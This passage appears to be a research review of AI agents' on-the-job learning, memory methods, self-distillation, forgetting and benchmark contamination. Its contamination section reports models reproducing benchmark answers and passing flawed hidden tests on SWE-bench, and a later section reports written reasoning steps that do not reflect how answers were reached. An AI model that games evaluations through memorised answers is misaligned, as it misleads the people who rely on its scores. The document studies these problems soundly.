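Agents with similar first scores may still differ in how much they know. Two accountants may make equally poor first drafts of a financial model, but if one has read more about such models, she will know what to try next. A newer language model may improve faster for the same reason, even if it learns no better from feedback.

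The measure also uses hours instead of attempts. A faster model can try more things in two hours, so its score can rise faster even if it learns no more from each attempt. Zhu and colleagues reply that newer models don't consistently submit more often, and that a larger share of their submissions improve on the previous best. That is good evidence that newer models make better use of the judge's feedback. But agents can run any number of their own tests between submissions, so the results don't show how much experience they need to learn something, or how large the gap in sample efficiency is between models and people.

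### A simulated first day at work

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents TraineeBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to find its way around an office, which neither the games nor the long tasks require. The agent plays a new intern with two to six tasks, such as auditing transactions or planning an advertising campaign, and has to interrupt them for meetings. A program fills 181 task templates with new names, files and figures, so an agent can't rely on having seen the answers.

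The instructions leave out things the agent needs, such as a password or the location of a manual, so it has to search the shared drive or ask simulated colleagues. The marketing manager, for example, tells the agent where the advertising handbook is only if it asks how to plan the campaign.

Across 50 scenarios, GLM-5 completed 45% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash 35%, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both 23%, and GPT-4o 13%. None of these is among the leading models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The differences between types of task are more useful than the overall scores. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 37% of the easy tasks and 8% of the hard ones, which have more hidden information and require more steps. Partial credit for GPT-5.1 was 53% on tasks that mainly involve extracting information from data and 37% on those where the agent has to discover clues.

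Fu and colleagues then tested whether a day's experience helps an agent. The agent worked through a set of tasks, received comments on each step it missed, and wrote down lessons. The next day it did the same kinds of task with new details. Its partial-credit score fell from 42% to 36% with GPT-4o and from 36% to 33% with DeepSeek-R1. Scores dropped by 11 or 12 points on the easy tasks but rose by 3 or 4 on the hard ones.

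Fu and colleagues suggest that the lessons often concerned a step that was no longer the problem. The agent got comments only on its mistakes, so after a fairly successful day it had few lessons, and these could mislead it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the agent on the second day without its notes, so harder details could account for part of the drop. They also tested only these two older models. More recent evidence comes from the games, where the stronger agents clearly benefited from experience.

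Hints from a person made a much bigger difference, raising GPT-4o's average on hard tasks from 24% to 83%. For the advertising campaign, the agent had to read a map of where potential customers live and choose the channels that would reach the most people within a budget. It scored 31% alone, 62% when a person supplied the correct population figures, and 85% when a person told it that this was a knapsack problem, a standard problem of choosing the most valuable items within a limit. With both hints, it scored 100%. The model could do the work once it knew which method to use, but it hadn't identified the method itself. The population figures spared it from reading the map, so not all of the gain came from making up for poor exploration.

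### Where agents stop exploring

Agents explore best when feedback shows them where they are losing points. Zhu and colleagues describe a 12-hour run in which GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data. The judge scored five parts of the result separately. After many changes to the signal processing had stopped helping, those scores showed that the agent was losing the most points on the motion of the two black holes. It concentrated on estimating their masses, and within an hour and 17 submissions, its score for that part rose from 64 to 89. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best total score by at least 0.1 points, but it kept the changes that worked, and the total rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run.

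Agents often stop exploring when they have a plan that works and no sign that a better one exists. In another run of the gem game, Opus 5 saw one combination fail, noted "never combine tier-3 gems", and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. This agent was working in OpenCode and could have gone back to its earlier results, so keeping the full record doesn't ensure that an agent will use it to question a conclusion.

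The intern agents similarly failed to ask people for information they needed. In one task, the agent found a fault with the company website but never asked the personnel department who maintained the site, so it couldn't discuss the fault with them. It also failed to ask a manager for the authorisation code. Likewise, nothing prompted the agent that missed the law firm's $23,500 to look further, because the two balances agreed.

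Even after an agent has learned the rules, it may not plan with them. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly noted which guests must not stay next to each other and which must avoid certain rooms. It then gave each guest the first safe room, until none remained for the last guest. It noticed the mistake only after failing, and in the next episode it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

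All three benchmarks give the agent many chances to fail and find out why. The gravitational-wave agent received 224 scores in half a day, and the players of the games got one after every episode. But a manager at a law firm may review the accounts only once a month, and an auditor may find a misplaced expense a year later, after the agent has closed another set of books the same way.

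## Can what an agent learns in one job be kept?

Suppose the law firm's auditor finds the misplaced $23,500 and explains the mistake to the agent. Next December, the agent should look for the same problem in other cases. Until then, it can keep the lesson in the model's current input, in notes outside the model, or in the model's weights.

### What each place loses

The *current input* can hold the complete record of the work, but this takes a lot of memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, so a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes. By comparison, pretraining left only about 0.075 bits in that model's weights for each token it read. Chen and colleagues also point out in *The Horizon Gap* that a system can have a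 very large input and still start every session from nothing.

*Notes* are easy to produce, they remain after the session ends, and the manager can read and correct them. But they leave out detail, and Patel doubts that they can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student play once, write down what went wrong and hand the page to another beginner.

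A model can store a skill in its *weights*, where it takes up none of the input. But the model uses the same weights for every task, so training on a new task can damage abilities it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Full records and notes

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared full records with several note-keeping systems in six domains, including sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

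gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record in its input, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most, at $62.80 per run.

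Asawa and colleagues conclude that the plain, full record beats dedicated memory systems, but not all their results support this. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2%, and the full record gained 20.1%. Sonnet's notepad carried over best to the first problem after conditions changed, while the full record helped more with adapting afterwards. Agents often held on to an early wrong belief even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

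Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on software projects in *MemDev-Bench*. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through up to 35 earlier tasks from a project and then attempted a later one. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it succeeded 35.3% of the time with no memory, 39.6% with the full record and 41.6% with notes from a system called A-Mem. The full record reduced the average number of steps from about 185 to 113, whereas A-Mem barely changed it. Chen, Liu and colleagues think this is because notes tend to omit how the agent went about the work. However, with the full record the agent processed about 33 million input tokens per task, five times as many as with A-Mem.

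Memory also caused new failures, which offset 6.9 of the 13.2 percentage points that A-Mem gained from new successes and left a net improvement of 6.3 points. The failures came mainly from agents reusing something they remembered without checking that it still applied. For example, an agent that remembers how the law firm treats contract lawyers could wrongly do the same in a case whose client has agreed to different terms.

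Notes can still transfer a method to new jobs if they leave out the particulars of the original one. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) describes ten written procedures, drawn from one collection of coding tasks, that improved results on two other benchmarks without changing the model's weights.

The broadest test on professional work is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for which more than 50 specialists wrote 120 sequences of five related assignments. In one sequence, a chip engineer works out which bug fixes apply to an old processor, tests them, and uses the findings to write notices to customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but agents carry notes and skills from one assignment to the next. With feedback and one chance to revise, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the sequences. Because an agent has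 to meet every criterion to reach the next assignment, a single early miss ends the sequence, so these low scores don't show how much the agents forgot.

### Turning failures into examples

An agent's notes on a failed attempt are often too general to help. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that identifies a useful goal the agent could have achieved along the way. In one run, an agent passed a grey star but failed to pick up a grey key. Reflexion, the method of writing brief lessons, produced advice to move more efficiently, while ECHO produced directions for fetching the star. If a later attempt yields shorter directions to the same goal, ECHO keeps those instead.

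Hu and colleagues tested this in ten small grid worlds, each with four objects spread over four rooms. The agent had to fetch objects 16 times in each world, starting from the same place each time. ECHO earned an average reward 80% higher than an agent with no such memory and 42% higher than the next-best method. The invented directions led the agent to the goal in 34 of 40 sampled cases.

The other test is closer to office work. The agent had to answer 248 questions by asking simulated colleagues in five organisations, without knowing in advance who had the information. Reflexion was the most accurate method, 4.6% ahead of ECHO, although ECHO saved about 1.6 messages per question. No method was best in every organisation. General notes may be more useful here because the agent mainly needs to learn who knows what. All the runs used GPT-4o, so newer models might benefit more or less from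 having their failures rewritten.

### Training the experience into the weights

The main method for moving a session's lessons into the weights is on-policy self-distillation. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that has the session's experience in its input and a student that doesn't.

1. The agent does some work, and the harness saves the record, including any corrections.
2. The student attempts a task from the same job without seeing the record.
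3. The teacher reads the student's attempt together with the record. At each token, it works out how probable it would have made every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

"On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has written itself. A common measure of the gap at one token is

sum of p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the student's probability for a possible next token, q is the teacher's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the student is classifying some contract lawyers' fees and gives "expense" a probability of 90% and "advance" 10%. The teacher, which has the auditor's explanation in its input, gives them 5% and 95%. The gap is about 3.4 bits. Where the two copies give the same probabilities, for example on the date of the entry, the gap is zero and no correction is needed.

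Self-distillation gives feedback at every token rather than a single pass or fail, so it can locate the mistake. It also doesn't need a program to check the final result. Patel adds that it avoids the main flaw of training the model just to predict the session's transcript. People get better at a job by retaining a few useful insights rather than memorising everything that happened each day.

### When the teacher has learned the wrong lesson

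None of these four steps checks whether the teacher is right. If the auditor had missed the $23,500, the record would show a close in which the fees went under expenses and nobody objected. The teacher would then train the student to repeat the mistake. The manager can't find and delete a mistake in the weights the way she can cross out a wrong note. Having users approve a week's work before the model trains on it, as Patel imagines, wouldn't help here, because the manager would have approved the accounts too.

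The teacher also gives worse guidance once the student has made mistakes. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model on simple mathematics. As researchers corrupted more of the preceding text, the teacher's accuracy in predicting the correct next token fell from 80.4% to 3.8%. A student's own mistakes may reduce accuracy less than artificial corruption does. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the student's attempt from the first error onwards.

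The teacher may also rely on information the student will never have. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows mathematically that, under one common version of the training, the student can at best match the average of what teachers with different information would predict. The student can learn a rule about lawyers' fees because it holds from one case to the next, but if the teacher uses this year's figures, which only it has seen, the student can learn only which figures are plausible. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, similarly finds that showing the teacher the full solution helps least and that something more abstract seems to work best.

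### How much of the experience survives

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant that is not on-policy. An agent first attempted each task several times with its earlier attempts in the input. Then, at each point in the record of those attempts, a teacher given a condensed version of the whole experience wrote what it would do next, and the student learned to produce the same decision without that experience in its input. This training required no further attempts at the tasks, which is useful when each attempt is expensive.

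The tests covered 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games. The students took them without the record.

| Method | Software tasks passed | Average game score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Training directly on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |
| Experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Experience kept in the input | 76.4% | 45.6 |

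Keeping the experience in the input raised the software score by 71.1 points, and distillation preserved 46.1 of them, or 64.8%. On the games, it preserved 93.4% of the gain. Reinforcement learning scored lower than distillation, despite using 9.6 times as many attempts on the software tasks and 57 times as many on the games. Distillation needs fewer attempts partly because it uses more computation. When the teacher wrote 16 training sequences per record instead of one, the share of the gain preserved on the software tasks rose from 31.8% to 64.8%.

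The software test favoured the method, because Gou and colleagues kept only records in which the agent succeeded after more than one attempt and tested the student model on the same tasks. A high score therefore partly reflects remembered fixes. On 494 new tasks, the success rate rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%. The increase was almost the same on code the agent had worked with (4.5% to 8.8%) as on unfamiliar code (4.7% to 8.9%). The model seems to have learned general habits for repairing software, with little sign of the reusable knowledge about particular projects that an employer would want most.

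Gou and colleagues also tried the on-policy version on two of the games. It preserved 9.1% and 0.4% of the improvement, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% for their own version. They suspect that a student without the experience rarely tries the good moves, so the teacher has few chances to reinforce them. Two games are too few to show which version is better, particularly as other researchers report good results with on-policy training.

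Gains built up when the researchers repeated the process. Over five rounds, with 20 attempts per game in total, the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0, even though they cleared the record after each round. But every round used the same six games, so the result doesn't show whether learning a second job would make an agent worse at the first.

### What new training overwrites

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as developers trained them on further instructions. Among models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more. Training on one new task after another also weakened the models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions.

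How much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used on-policy self-distillation with a teacher that had seen an expert's demonstration. They report that a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at earlier ones, while ordinary training on demonstrations caused much more forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that self-distillation gave a better balance between learning a new skill and forgetting than GRPO, the group-comparison method. Ordinary training on the teacher's successful answers taught the model less and made it forget more.

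A likely reason is that text the student wrote itself requires smaller changes to the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes that forgetting is proportional to how far an update moves the model. If so, on-policy training may protect old skills by keeping the model close to what it already does, but the games suggest that this can also prevent it from learning moves it would never try.

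Other methods restrict which changes training can make. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) breaks each table of weights into directions, ordered by how much they contribute, and protects the top 99%. Training only in the remaining directions matched the accuracy of unrestricted training on the new task and preserved the earlier abilities. *Local Support Learning* (2026) limits each update to inputs like those that produced it. This would help the law firm, because a rule about its own advances shouldn't change how the model treats lawyers' fees elsewhere. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that updating the weights need not cause severe forgetting.

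Even so, a model can later lose what it learned in training. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found that whether a model keeps a fact depends on how developers train it on later facts. In some cases, the model stopped giving the fact in its answers, although its probabilities still showed a trace of it.

### Tests over successive tasks

*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) arranges 273 software tasks from eight projects into sequences to measure learning and forgetting together. It defines forgetting as the average drop from an agent's best score on each earlier task to its final score on that task. An agent that passed 80% of reconciliations in March but 65% after learning payroll in April would have a forgetting score of 15 percentage points. The benchmark also measures forward transfer, which is how much better an agent does on the next task because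 of the earlier ones.

Their own trial was inconclusive. Agents with memory did no better than those without it, but the testing software didn't fit the rearranged tasks, pass rates were generally below 8.5%, and the agents' memory probably filled up with failed attempts. *MemDev-Bench* shows more clearly whether earlier coding work helps with later tasks, but it tests stored experience, not weight updates.

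*ACLArena* (2026) examines weight updates in agents trained on different kinds of task in succession. Different tasks require weight changes that are only partly compatible, so learning one task improves some skills and damages others. An agent could therefore have a good average score but have lost a skill that a particular employer needs.

### Would a longer input be enough?

Some people expect longer inputs to make weight updates unnecessary. Patel, who disagrees, describes their argument. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive, so if a model could hold six months of work in its input and learn well from it, nobody would need to change its weights. The direct comparisons so far give this view some support. The full record produced the largest gain in Asawa and colleagues' tests, and Gou and colleagues' agent did better on software with the experience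 in its input than after distillation.

But those comparisons cover tens of attempts or tasks, not months of work. Suppose an agent does four tasks a day, each producing 80,000 tokens, about the average for the software records. After 125 working days it has 40 million tokens. At Llama 3's rate, the stored results would fill about 13 terabytes. Patel accepts that newer designs can compress these results and doesn't think the architecture is the main obstacle. But he argues that people generalise well because they condense their experience instead of keeping all of it available. He also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that a model may perform worse on inputs longer than those it trained on.

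The best method for the law firm depends on what its agent has to remember. A note is enough to record that one partner sends in his bills late, and the manager can correct the note if the partner becomes punctual. The case for weight updates is stronger for judgement that nobody can write down, such as sensing which accounts look wrong. But there is little evidence that an agent can learn such judgement from one employer's records, given the small gains on new software tasks. Patel expects agents to combine the two approaches by the end of 2027, working from their input for a week before the model trains on what they learned.

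### What developers have put into products

The products available in late 2026 mostly rely on inputs and notes. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex follow set procedures for saving memories and skills, but the agent can choose what to keep within those procedures. Claude Code and Codex also condense a conversation automatically when it gets long.

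Cursor, a code editor, updates a model's weights from everyday use. Patel reports that the model behind its Tab feature, which suggests edits, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept. This works because every request provides training data for the same task. Patel says that no product has yet trained a model continuously on different things for different users, because one user's sessions don't provide enough data.

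A shared model of this kind would be unlikely to learn the law firm's practices. If a bookkeeping model learned from all its customers' corrections, and most firms recorded contract lawyers as an expense, the model would get better at suggesting "expense". At Cursor's volume, a firm that made 1,000 requests a day would supply one in every 400,000 requests, and only a few of the firm's requests would concern client advances.

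## What happens when a task departs from the training data?

An agent that can't keep what it learns at one firm has to rely on what it learned in training. At the law firm, that training will often be enough, because checking a bank statement against a ledger is much the same everywhere. But it isn't enough for recording the $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees, which most firms would record as an expense. Researchers have tried to measure how much worse models get in such cases. It is hard to find tasks that are certainly new to a model, and to change familiar tasks without also making them harder.

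### Four kinds of departure

A task can differ from the training data in at least four ways, and the law firm's books could contain all of them:

- *Changed surface form.* The ledger calls client cost advances "recoverable matter disbursements" and puts the columns in an unusual order, but the accounting is the same.
- *Rare case.* A client goes bankrupt in the middle of a lawsuit, and the firm has to work out how much of its advance it can still expect to recover.
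- *New combination of known skills.* The firm pays an expert witness in euros and will recover the money in dollars. The model has seen many examples of client advances and of currency conversion, but perhaps none that involve both.
- *New rules.* Congress changes how firms must tax these advances after the model's training has ended.

When only the wording of a task changes, everything the agent knows still applies, provided it recognises the task. When the rules change, part of what it knows is wrong, and well-practised habits produce errors. Real jobs often mix several of these differences, so a low score on unfamiliar work doesn't show which one caused it.

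### How to tell whether a task is new

Developers of the leading models keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't look up whether it contained a given task. They can instead count how much similar material is public. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) did this for programming languages and found 684,596 projects labelled as Python on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. A model's training data probably contains little Shakespeare code, but the count can't show that it contains none.

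Another method is to test whether a model can supply details it would be unlikely to know without having seen the test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstruct missing parts of test questions. The models succeeded much less often with newly written finance and machine-learning problems than with questions from existing benchmarks.

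However, a correct guess doesn't prove that a model memorised the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file for coding problems from a benchmark up to 76% of the time, and for files from outside the benchmark up to 53% of the time. Only the difference between the two figures is evidence of memorisation.

### How contamination raises scores

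Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured its effect by causing it deliberately. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples. A copy trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks averaged 53.3%. The contaminated copy scored 40.0% on one mathematics competition, compared with 21.7% for the clean one, but both scored 77.5% on another. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a better average, 61.2%, but the contaminated copy beat that version on two of the six benchmarks.

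The best-documented case among leading models is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the code and a description of a bug, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it.

One reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description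 for some problems. Gemini did so in one case when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model could recall, so the audit shows contamination in all three but not how much it raised their scores.

The other reason was faulty tests. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for, and another 5.1% had other faults.

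The 59.4% figure applies only to problems chosen because a model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set if all the others are sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate for the whole set at 5–10%. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time of the audit was already 80.9%. To score above 84%, an agent has to pass flawed tests, which is easier if it has already seen the answers.

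*BenchChecker* (2026) found that excluding contaminated cases lowered the scores of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%, which would turn a score of 80% into about 71%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test, the largest fall was 55.9%. The agents may have been able to solve some of the excluded problems without the contamination, so these figures could overstate how much it inflated the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, all ten entries lost more than 20% on problems that take a developer one to four hours, but less than 10% on those that take under an hour. Scores therefore seem less trustworthy on the harder problems, where people most want to know what agents can do.

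Newer models still have this problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that some models reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers even before developers have trained them on tasks. It also looks for agents that mention a hidden test rule while working. In one task, an agent must harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, but the instructions don't give the singers' ranges. Anyone trained in music knows roughly how high a soprano can sing, so an agent's answer would be suspicious only if it matched the test's exact limits.

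### Private code and altered tasks

If contamination inflates scores, agents should do worse on code that has never been public. SWE-Bench Pro allows this comparison because, according to Scale Labs, it has 731 tasks from open-source projects and 276 from the private code of startups. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. With so few private tasks, Claude's drop could be due to chance, but GPT-5's is probably real. Even a real drop doesn't prove contamination, because the startups' code may be harder to work on.

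These results also date from 2025. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, but by either of OpenAI's two counts, more than 23% of all tasks had hidden requirements, overly strict tests or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of those would score less than 77%, so the leading model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed what the tests required or have seen the answers.

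A more controlled method is to alter tasks that agents already do well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks. Agents' scores dropped sharply, which suggests that they had learned the original tasks rather than the general skill. But a small edit can make a programming task much harder, and human programmers would have to attempt both versions to show whether that happened here.

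*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives three conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of ability. The tasks must resemble the work in question, the agent must not have had access to the solution, and the tests must reject wrong answers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is designed to meet these conditions with 100 tasks that experts wrote from scratch for unfamiliar code. Its developers compared the tasks with 93 public datasets to rule out close copies, and they keep 76 of the tasks private.

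### Familiar questions with an unfamiliar answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a small change to multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. Six models answered both versions in March and April 2025.

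| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which reasoned through the medicine would score the same on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the altered questions are harder. An unsure doctor can answer the original by choosing the option that looks best, but has to be confident enough to reject every treatment on the list to answer the altered version. People would probably do worse on the altered questions too. A change of appearance can hurt people's performance, as it did for the players in Dubey and colleagues' video game. No people took the altered test,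 so the best models may have remained ahead of doctors.

The differences between models are better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same on the original questions but 25 points apart on the altered ones. Harder questions can't fully explain this gap, since both models answered the same ones. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had the smallest drops, were the only models in the test trained to reason at length before answering. That training may have made them rely less on familiar answer patterns, although two models and 68 questions are too few to be sure.

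Changing the order of the answer options is a cleaner test because it shouldn't make a question harder for a person. Sharma and Chopra cite research from 2024 in which reordering lowered accuracy on a broad set of exam questions by up to 13%. That result strongly suggests that models of the time relied on superficial patterns, but it is weak evidence about models of late 2026.

Medical benchmarks can also avoid old questions. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six leading models with a round-robin benchmark that researchers can regenerate with new questions. They start from the observation that models do well on specialist exam questions but worse on complex medical reasoning. That gap alone isn't evidence of brittleness, because complex cases are harder for doctors too.

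### New combinations of known steps

In earlier tests, such as the 2024 school-mathematics test GSM-Symbolic, irrelevant phrases or altered symbols could substantially lower models' scores. But nobody outside the companies that built the models knew how much the altered questions differed from the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on data they made themselves.

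The data consisted of puzzles built from two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so CASE becomes PNFR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so CASE becomes ASEC. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, either the same one twice or one of each, and the model writes out the intermediate step before its answer.

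The two operations can be paired in four ways. On pairs from their training data, the models got 100% of the puzzles entirely right. When they had trained on three pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got only 0.01% entirely right, even though they had practised both operations. Their intermediate steps were correct every time, but their final answers were wrong.

The opposite also happened when models that had practised the two different operations in one order were tested on the other order. They always gave the right answer, but with the wrong steps. They had repeated the steps they knew, and the answer was still right because CASE becomes NFRP in either order. In these puzzles, a reader could not tell from the written reasoning whether the answer was right.

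After training on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings of three or five letters, and they sometimes added or removed letters to make four. Stray symbols in the question lowered scores too, and inserting a symbol lowered them more than deleting or replacing one.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a formula for the largest error to expect on new cases:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

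R_test is the expected error on the test cases, and R_train is the average error on the n training examples. B is the largest possible error on a single case. Δ measures how much the two sets of cases differ, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they have nothing in common. The last term allows for chance in the choice of training examples, and the formula holds with probability 1 − δ. The limit on the test error rises as the cases become less familiar, but the error itself may not. In the puzzles with an unseen pair, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The formula therefore can't predict the error on those puzzles, and the argument depends on the experiments.

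The main objection to the experiments is that the training was so narrow. A model trained on only three pairs of operations can learn them as three separate procedures, and nothing in its training rewards it for learning that any operation can follow any other. Leading models have been trained on an enormous variety of combinations. The small models also picked up the new pair quickly after further training on only about 0.015% of the unseen cases.

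Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they trained further on the puzzles. Size alone is therefore less likely to solve the problem, although the larger models also learned the puzzles from narrow data. The experiments show that a model can write convincing steps without having learned a general method, but not how often this happens with a broadly trained agent, which could also write a short program to solve such a puzzle.

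### Unfamiliar programming languages

Obscure programming languages can be used to test whether a model can follow new rules while solving a familiar problem. Sharma and Chopra gave models 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages, even with the full documentation in its input and, in some setups, up to five tries with error messages. Adding three example programs raised scores by less than a percentage point on average.

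Sharma, Thorat and Chopra repeated the test with four of the languages in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026). This time the models worked as agents that could save files, run their programs any number of times, and submit each solution up to three times.

| Agent | Average in four obscure languages | Brainfuck | SWE-bench Verified |
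|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 99.7% | 98.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 15.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 6.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 5.0% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 5.0% | 76.8% |

Without these tools, GPT-5.4 had solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them, so even simple programs are long and easy to break. The two strongest agents mostly avoided writing it directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand that failed, then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, which passed. When the researchers banned this method, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

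Weaker agents had trouble carrying out the strategy even when they knew about it. Given a written description of it, Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. With a small library of Python helper code that contained no solutions, it solved 64. The same library raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5's only from 4 to 7.

An agent can deal with unfamiliar material by turning it into something familiar, so these results undermine any general claim that agents fail outside their training data. But this was possible in the test because the problems were easy once the agent could work in Python, and because the agent could tell immediately whether a program worked by running it. The law firm's agent could similarly convert a strangely formatted ledger into an ordinary spreadsheet, but it can't run a program to find out whether a fee is an advance.

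The low scores are also hard to interpret. The inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test any programmers for comparison. They also don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the agents.

With more ordinary programming languages, unfamiliarity may mainly make agents use more tokens. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* tested five recent models in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and found consistent differences in token use between the languages. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote code that wouldn't compile and sometimes worked out a solution in Python first.

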